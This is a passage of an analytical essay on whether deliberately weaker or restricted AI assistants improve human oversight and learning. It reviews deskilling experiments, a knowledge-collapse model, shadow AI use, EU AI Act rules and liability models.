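Neither group's unaided rate changed significantly, and the margins of error make a lasting fall as large as the Polish one unlikely. But the trial didn't count smaller polyps, which may be the ones the Polish doctors missed. The less experienced doctors had also gained about 17 more months of practice by the last phase, which could hide some loss of skill.

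Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The Polish drop may be a temporary lapse that disappears once doctors stop using AI altogether. If so, the doctors were looking less carefully but had not lost their skill. A hospital would then need to worry about days when the AI is switched off, but it would not need a worse AI to protect long-term skill. Even the temporary lapse is uncertain, because they also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection did not decline while AI was in use.

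### A chatbot that won't give the answer

People who are still learning have more to lose, because they may never acquire the skill. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested this at a Turkish high school in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, giving nearly 1,000 pupils different kinds of help with mathematics. In each study session, pupils practised with their notes and textbook, then took an exam without any help. During practice, one group also had GPT Base, an ordinary chatbot built on GPT-4. A second group had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but gave hints without revealing the answer (KQED, *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*). A third group had no AI.

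Pupils with GPT Base got grades 48% higher than the no-AI group in practice but 17% lower in the exam. Those with GPT Tutor did 127% better in practice and about as well as the no-AI group in the exam. Pupils often asked GPT Base for solutions and copied them, but Bastani and colleagues report that the pupils didn't think they had learned any less.

This is the most direct test of an assistant deliberately made less helpful, and the restriction seems to have prevented most of the harm. But the experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit came from withholding answers, because teachers had also helped to write GPT Tutor's instructions, which may have made its hints better than GPT Base's. Nor does it support making an AI less accurate, since GPT Tutor wasn't less accurate than GPT Base.

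GPT Tutor also didn't help pupils learn more than they would have with only their notes and textbook. That matters more to a school than to a firm, because a school has no use for the practice answers, while a firm can sell the work its trainees do as they learn. An assistant that greatly improves today's work and leaves learning unchanged would be a clear gain for a firm.

Later experiments also found that people did worse after losing access to an AI. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave some online participants GPT-5 while they solved fraction problems, then removed it without warning for the last three. In the first experiment, people who had used the AI solved 57% of those three problems, compared with 74% for people who had never had it.

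That gap probably overstates the effect. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people with AI could reach three by copying its answers. The exclusions removed 26% of the group without AI and only 3% of the group with it, leaving more weak solvers in the AI group. In a second experiment with 585 people, the researchers based exclusions on an unaided test at the start. The gap shrank to six points (71% for the AI group compared with 77%) but was still statistically significant. People in the AI group also skipped slightly more problems, but that difference could be due to chance.

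How people used the AI seemed to matter. Those who said they mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems alone, while those who asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. Because participants chose how to use the AI, this gap may partly reflect existing differences between them. They also earned the same whether they were right or wrong, and had little reason to persist once the AI was gone. Results after 10 to 15 minutes can show missed practice or lost motivation, but not the decay of an established skill.

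*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a logic-puzzle experiment in which people who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute alone, compared with 3.86 for people who hadn't. Weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask, so the help may not have caused the difference. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) covers a longer period, using millions of interactions on a commercial mathematics platform in the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release. It links generative AI to less study time and less learning, but the students weren't randomly assigned to use AI, and FutureEd notes that the paper hasn't yet been peer reviewed.

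Other results are more favourable. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, an experiment with 274 people, those who saw mathematics help written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, and those with no help by about 2%. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) concludes that the recent experiments don't establish lasting skill loss. It describes a randomised study by Shen and Tamkin, in which programmers with AI learned less about an unfamiliar software library, and another by Karny and colleagues, which found no later loss or gain.

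These studies give firms more reason to control when trainees can get answers than to make the answers worse. Bastani and colleagues cite a precedent from aviation, where the US Federal Aviation Administration recommended that pilots limit their use of autopilot so that they could still fly safely when it failed. Following that recommendation did not require making the autopilot worse.

### When the whole community stops learning

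A person's effort can also teach others. A programmer who tracks down an unusual bug might publish the solution, which saves thousands of others the trouble but earns the programmer very little. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, model what happens when AI removes the need to investigate such problems.

In their model, people need general knowledge that everyone shares, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of their own case, such as a patient's symptoms. Knowledge of the case is useless without the general knowledge. Effort teaches people about their own case and adds a little to the general knowledge. Each person's addition to the general knowledge is too small to affect their own results, so they ignore it when deciding how hard to work. The AI gives advice only about the individual case.

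In the simplest version, a decision succeeds only if the person is right about both. The model then comes down to two equations:

e^(α−1) = λ_I × G(X) × g(1/σ² + λ_I e + τ)

1/X_next = 1/(X + λ_G I e) + Σ²

The first equation determines effort, e. X is the precision of shared knowledge, and G(X) is the chance that it is good enough. The AI's precision is τ, and 1/σ² is the precision of what people know about their case before any effort. The function g gives the value of slightly more information about the case, which falls as people know more about it. A more precise AI therefore lowers effort, while more precise shared knowledge raises it. The parameters λ_I and λ_G measure how much effort teaches people about their case and about the world, respectively. α determines how quickly effort becomes burdensome.

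The second equation shows what the next generation inherits. I is the number of people who pool what they learn, and Σ² measures how fast changes in the world make old knowledge obsolete. If people make less effort, they add less to shared knowledge, and the next generation has less reason to make an effort.

To see the long-run effect, let α be 2, λ_I and σ² be 1, λ_G I be 10 and Σ² be 0.1.

| Right about the case without any effort | Effort, compared with no AI | Right about the case after effort | Shared knowledge is right | Decision succeeds |
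|---|---|---|---|---|
| 68% (no AI) | 100% | 72% | 94% | 68% |
| 89% | 31% | 89% | 86% | 76% |
| 97% | 5% | 97% | 67% | 65% |
| 99.7% | 0.3% | 99.7% | 37% | 37% |

In a model by Acemoglu and colleagues, a moderately good AI helps people, but a nearly perfect one eventually leaves them worse off than no AI. They prove that, under a mild condition on what people know beforehand, welfare always falls once the AI is accurate enough. Each generation judges the AI correctly and does the best it can with the knowledge it inherits, but still leaves less knowledge to the next.

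The losses take a long time to appear. When the 97% AI first arrives, shared knowledge is still right 94% of the time, so decisions succeed 92% of the time. In this example, the success rate stays above the original 68% for about a dozen generations. Acemoglu and colleagues judge policies by their long-run average, which gives these early gains no weight. Someone who cares more about the near future could reasonably choose the 97% AI.

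### What the collapse depends on

Shared knowledge disappears entirely at a finite level of AI accuracy only if effort responds very strongly to incentives. The elasticity of effort, here 1/(α − 1), is roughly the percentage by which effort falls when the return to it falls by 1%. It is 1 in the table. If it is above 4, a community with little shared knowledge stops learning so quickly that it loses the rest, and beyond some level of AI accuracy every community ends up with none.

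The threshold is 4 because, when X is close to zero, maintaining knowledge takes effort proportional to X², while people supply effort proportional to X raised to half the elasticity. If the elasticity is above 4, the effort they supply shrinks faster than the effort needed as X approaches zero. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026), a critique of the model, points out that nobody has measured this elasticity.

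The critique also objects to the assumption that AI can't produce general knowledge, and changing that assumption makes a large difference. Suppose the AI in the table adds 0.5 to the precision of shared knowledge in each generation, about a quarter of what people added before they had AI. Decisions then succeed 81% of the time with the 89% AI and 84% with the 99.7% AI, so the more accurate AI is better even in the long run. Acemoglu and colleagues do consider AI that makes discoveries, which they think is most realistic where software can check the results, as with formal proofs. They show that more accurate AI advice still reduces shared knowledge in this case, but they don't show that it makes people worse off.

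They also let a more accurate AI improve how well people pool what they have learned. Shared knowledge still vanishes as the AI approaches perfection, unless pooling improves quickly enough to offset the fall in effort. It also vanishes when people can separate learning about their own case from learning about the world, so long as some connection remains. But the model has no researchers or teachers whose job is to add to general knowledge or pass it on. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model's generations don't overlap and that everyone in them is the same. She argues that including older people would change the results about when knowledge collapses.

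The critique cites a 25% fall in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. This fits the model, but the number of posts is a poor measure of knowledge. Programmers may have stopped asking questions that the site had already answered, or they may be learning the same things from a chatbot.

If the model is right, a government could preserve knowledge by adding random noise to the AI's advice. Where shared knowledge could collapse, Acemoglu and colleagues recommend withholding the advice completely until that knowledge has recovered, then permanently limiting the advice's accuracy. A single firm would have little reason to do this, because it would lose the better advice while the benefits went mostly to others.

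A government would also find it hard to choose the limit. Acemoglu and colleagues show that when a very large community pools its knowledge, the best level of AI precision is 1/α of the level that causes collapse. Collapse is possible only when α is below 1.25, so the best level is more than 80% of the level that causes collapse. A regulator who overestimated the collapse level by 25% could set the limit high enough to cause collapse.

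Pooling human knowledge more widely always helps in the model, and it doesn't require making the AI worse. But using AI to pool it could cause other problems. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) finds that a system which updates too quickly can't reliably improve learning across a wide range of settings, while systems trained on local or specialised information can. Replacing those specialised systems with a single global one makes people worse informed about at least one thing they need to know.

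## Is it practical and legitimate to supply a worse AI?

Suppose a weaker AI would lead to better final decisions, as in the first comparison of AIs A and B. On its own, A is right 80% of the time and B 90%. The worker earns $4 for each correct final decision and catches 80% of A's mistakes but only 40% of B's, so final decisions are correct 96% of the time with A and 94% with B. To gain those two percentage points, the firm has to keep its staff using A and justify A's extra mistakes to the people they affect.

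### Workers with their own AI

The worker prefers B because it leaves them $16 better off per 100 decisions, after subtracting the burden of effort. A worker who can open a chatbot on their phone therefore has a reason to bypass the firm's choice.

Many people already use AI that their employer hasn't approved, often called shadow AI. Help Net Security's *Turns out the C-suite loves shadow AI* (2026) reports a survey in which 65% of decision-makers and 31% of other employees did so. One reason was that the approved tools didn't meet their needs, and a deliberately weak tool would give more people that reason. Nearly a third of employees said they would continue even if the rules banned it and they could face disciplinary action.

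Estimates of unapproved AI use at work vary widely. In a survey in TechRadar's *'Shadow AI becomes a massive enterprise liability'*, two in three office professionals had used AI they knew wasn't permitted. Help Net Security's *Shadow AI risks deepen as 31% of users get no employer training* puts the share who use AI outside the IT department's control at between a fifth and a third. These surveys come from companies that sell technology to employers, and they asked different questions. In an MIT study reported by Fortune (2025), only 40% of companies had bought official subscriptions to language models, but staff at over 90% of companies regularly used personal AI tools for work.

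A firm can prevent this in some jobs. A radiologist can't easily run a hospital's scans through a chatbot, and an AI that approves payments may need records that outside tools can't access. Supplying a weaker AI is much less practical for writing, programming or anything else that a worker can paste into another window. If staff secretly used B, the firm might not find out. It would see 94% joint accuracy and could conclude that A had failed to keep them alert.

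### The temptation to switch

In Athey and colleagues' model, the worker knows how capable the AI is before deciding how hard to work. But a firm can often change the AI later without announcing it. The next table shows joint accuracy for each combination of the AI the worker expects and the AI the firm supplies.

| | Worker expects A | Worker expects B |
|---|---|---|
| Firm supplies A | 96% | 88% |
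| Firm supplies B | 98% | 94% |

Whatever workers expect, the firm does better by supplying B. Once workers are used to checking A carefully, switching to B raises joint accuracy to 98% until they notice that mistakes have become rarer. But workers who foresee the switch will check less carefully from the start, leaving the firm with 94% when it could have had 96% by committing to A.

The firm could commit to the older version by signing a long contract for it or by showing staff which version they are using. This works only if the firm can stick to its decision, which gets harder with each new release. A loses its advantage if B's developer halves B's error rate even once.

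AI can improve quickly. With web access, GPT-5.6 Sol made about half as many mistakes as GPT-4o on Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checking statements. A firm could keep the version it has and review that decision when a new one arrives, rather than find the ideal accuracy for every release. But it would still need to know how its staff respond to the new version, and a wrong guess could make results much worse, because a moderately weakened AI is often worse than either the best AI or no AI.

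### Would a warning work as well?

The worker in this example responds to how accurate they think the AI is, so the firm could supply B and change what the worker believes about it.

| Worker believes B is right | Share of B's mistakes caught | Joint accuracy | Worker's payoff per 100 decisions, after effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% of the time | 20% | 92% | $366 |
| 90% (the truth) | 40% | 94% | $368 |
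| 80% | 80% | 98% | $360 |

If the worker overrates B, an honest warning improves the firm's results and benefits the worker. Oytana and Obidzinski (2025), in *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules*, show why overrating an AI can matter more when it is very reliable. Overrating it by one percentage point makes little difference when it is right 80% of the time. But someone who thinks a 98% accurate AI is right 99% of the time expects half as many mistakes as it makes. They also point out that a developer with no competitors has no financial reason to correct users' overestimate, though a rival might.

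People might stop heeding a warning as they get used to it, whereas a weaker AI keeps making mistakes that staff can see. But in Beck and colleagues' experiment, seeing mistakes didn't help workers catch later ones, and in Bowden and colleagues' simulation, changing only the instructions made people more watchful.

An honest warning can't raise joint accuracy above 94% in the example, because a worker who knows the truth will still relax. To reach 98%, the firm would have to convince the worker that B is right only 80% of the time. This lie would cost the worker $8 per 100 decisions in effort they wouldn't have chosen to make. The firm could pay them an extra $8, but it couldn't explain why without revealing the lie. Saying that B is right "at least 80%" of the time would be true, but it would work only if it misled the worker.

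The lie might also backfire. Staff who get feedback will eventually work out that B is better than the firm claimed, and may then ignore the firm's genuine warnings. Until they work it out, they may overrule good advice, as many of Dell'Acqua's recruiters did. A firm that doesn't want staff to rely on a precise figure can honestly decline to give one.

### People who bear the mistakes

Patients, job applicants and customers usually have no say in which AI a firm uses. Suppose that out of 100 cases, the weaker AI, A, gets the same ten wrong as B, plus ten more. If the worker misses two of A's extra mistakes, two people get a wrong decision only because the firm chose A.

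The firm could reply that the worker's extra attention protects four other people, because with A the worker misses only two of the ten mistakes that both AIs make, compared with six with B. Before anyone knows which cases will go wrong, each person faces a 4% risk with A and a 6% risk with B, and would sensibly prefer A. This is a good reply if everyone faces a similar risk, but a weaker one if A's extra mistakes fall mainly on one group, such as patients with a rare condition. It also doesn't apply to a hospital that accepts more mistakes today to make its trainees more skilled in future, since today's patients get nothing in return.

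Patients could also object that the hospital had other ways to keep its staff attentive. If staff checked B as carefully as they check A, joint accuracy would be 98%. A hospital that chose A without trying to achieve this would accept two avoidable mistakes per 100 patients.

Planted errors are easier to defend, because the firm can correct them before they harm anyone. The firm can also tell its staff that the errors are there and how common they are, so it doesn't have to mislead them.

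The firm does have to remove the planted errors reliably. Suppose an AI makes one mistake in every 1,000 outputs, and the firm plants errors in 50 of those outputs. If the software fails to remove one of the 50 planted errors, it adds as many mistakes as the AI makes. A hospital could avoid this risk by planting errors in copies of old cases instead of in the reports of patients waiting for treatment.

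### What the EU AI Act would allow

The EU AI Act sets requirements for AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. Its accuracy rule, on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires an "appropriate level of accuracy", not necessarily the highest possible. A provider could argue that a lower level is appropriate if it leads to better decisions, but would need much stronger evidence than anyone has published.

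Other parts of Article 15 are more restrictive. Providers have to declare their system's accuracy in the instructions, so they couldn't understate it to make users more careful. The system must also perform consistently throughout its life and be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults. These requirements would make it hard to justify inserting real faults or varying the AI's reliability to keep people watching, even though people in Parasuraman and colleagues' simulation caught more failures when reliability varied.

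According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on its output) and override it. The power to override is hard to reconcile with what Athey and colleagues call unreliable AI, which is deliberately kept weak but has the final say. Planting errors and telling staff about them seems more compatible with the article, because staff can still judge how reliable the AI is.

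Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), who examine the legal implications of the reference to automation bias, describe the provider's duty as enabling awareness. But the clerk who checks 100 invoices to find one error may already know that they approve too quickly and still have almost no reason to slow down. Neither article explicitly requires anyone to measure or reward careful checking.

For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd, Article 14 instead requires at least two people to verify each match separately, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. This adds scrutiny without weakening the AI, but each checker may make less effort because the other is also checking. If two workers checked B's output and each earned $4 for a correct decision, each would catch 29% of its mistakes instead of 40%. Together they would catch 49%, compared with 64% if each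 still caught 40%.

As of October 2026, these requirements don't yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved their start to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market before those dates will generally fall under the rules only if their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private company that keeps an old AI might therefore avoid the accuracy rule altogether, whatever its reason for not upgrading.

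### Who pays when the AI is wrong

Liability law can also affect how carefully people check. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025) compares a rule that makes the AI's operator pay for harm to others with one that makes its developer pay.

In their model, an operator chooses between a safe action worth nothing and a risky one. In one numerical example, the risky action is worth 4 to the operator, but in 30% of cases it would cause harm of 20 to someone else and damage of 4 to the operator's reputation. An AI recommends one of the two actions, but sometimes it hallucinates: its recommendation rests on false information and is no better than a coin toss. Checking a recommendation to take the risky action lowers the operator's payoff by 0.2 and exposes 80% of these hallucinations.

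If the operator is liable, they check the AI's advice when it is right between about 57% and 95% of the time. With a worse AI they always choose the safe action, and with a better one they follow its advice unchecked. This is the socially efficient amount of checking, because the operator bears all the losses from a bad decision. But the developer doesn't invest in accuracy, because buyers can't see the improvement and so won't pay for it.

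If the developer is liable, it invests in accuracy to reduce the compensation it has to pay. The operator then risks only their reputation, which isn't enough in this example to make checking worthwhile. The table applies the model's formulas to two starting levels of accuracy.

| | AI starts at 75%: operator liable | AI starts at 75%: developer liable | AI starts at 90%: operator liable | AI starts at 90%: developer liable |
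|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's accuracy after investment | 75% | 82% | 90% | 95% |
| Operator checks favourable advice | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Cases of harm per 100 decisions | 1.5 | 5.5 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Total value per 100 decisions | 112 | 99 | 204 | 219 |

Operator liability is better with the weaker AI because checking prevents a lot of harm. Developer liability becomes better once the starting accuracy passes about 83%. In the last column, more people are harmed than if the operator were liable, but the operator also takes the profitable risky action more often. This counts as an improvement in the model because of the model's assumption that money fully compensates victims, which is hard to accept for harms such as a missed cancer.

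These results depend on how much the operator's reputation matters. De Chiara and colleagues show that an operator whose reputation could suffer greatly may check even when the developer is liable, and may sometimes check more than is efficient.

They also consider making the developer liable only if the operator has checked the AI's advice. This leads to too much checking, and some of it may be only for show. If a court can't verify what the check found, an operator with little reputation at stake may discover that the advice is unreliable and follow it anyway, knowing that the developer will pay.

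Making the operator liable for harm doesn't remove the usual argument for a weaker AI, because in the model behind that argument the operator already both checks the AI's work and pays for the harm. In a hospital, the radiologist checks but the hospital may pay. The hospital then has good reason to want careful checking, but it still has to give the radiologist a reason to check carefully, through pay, rules or the design of the work.

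Liability could lead a developer to make an AI less accurate even when no employer has asked for this. In Oytana and Obidzinski's model, users make less effort as the AI improves, and a developer who shares the liability pays for some of the mistakes they then miss. This gives the developer a reason to make the AI less accurate than would be best for society. If users judge the AI correctly, making them fully liable avoids the problem. If they overrate it, sharing the liability sometimes helps, but it also gives them less reason to check, so their effort may rise or fall overall.
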